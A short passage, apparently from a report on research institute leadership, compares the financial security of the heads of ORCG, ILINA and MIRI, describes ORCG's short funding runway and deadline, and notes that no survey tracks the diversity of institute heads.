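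The leaders of ORCG and ILINA have less security than the other leaders discussed here, except the head of an institute that has closed. MIRI can draw on its savings, but ORCG started with enough money for three months, and two years later it set itself a one-month deadline to save most of its programme. There is no survey of institute heads, so nobody can tell whether they have become more diverse in gender or ethnicity.
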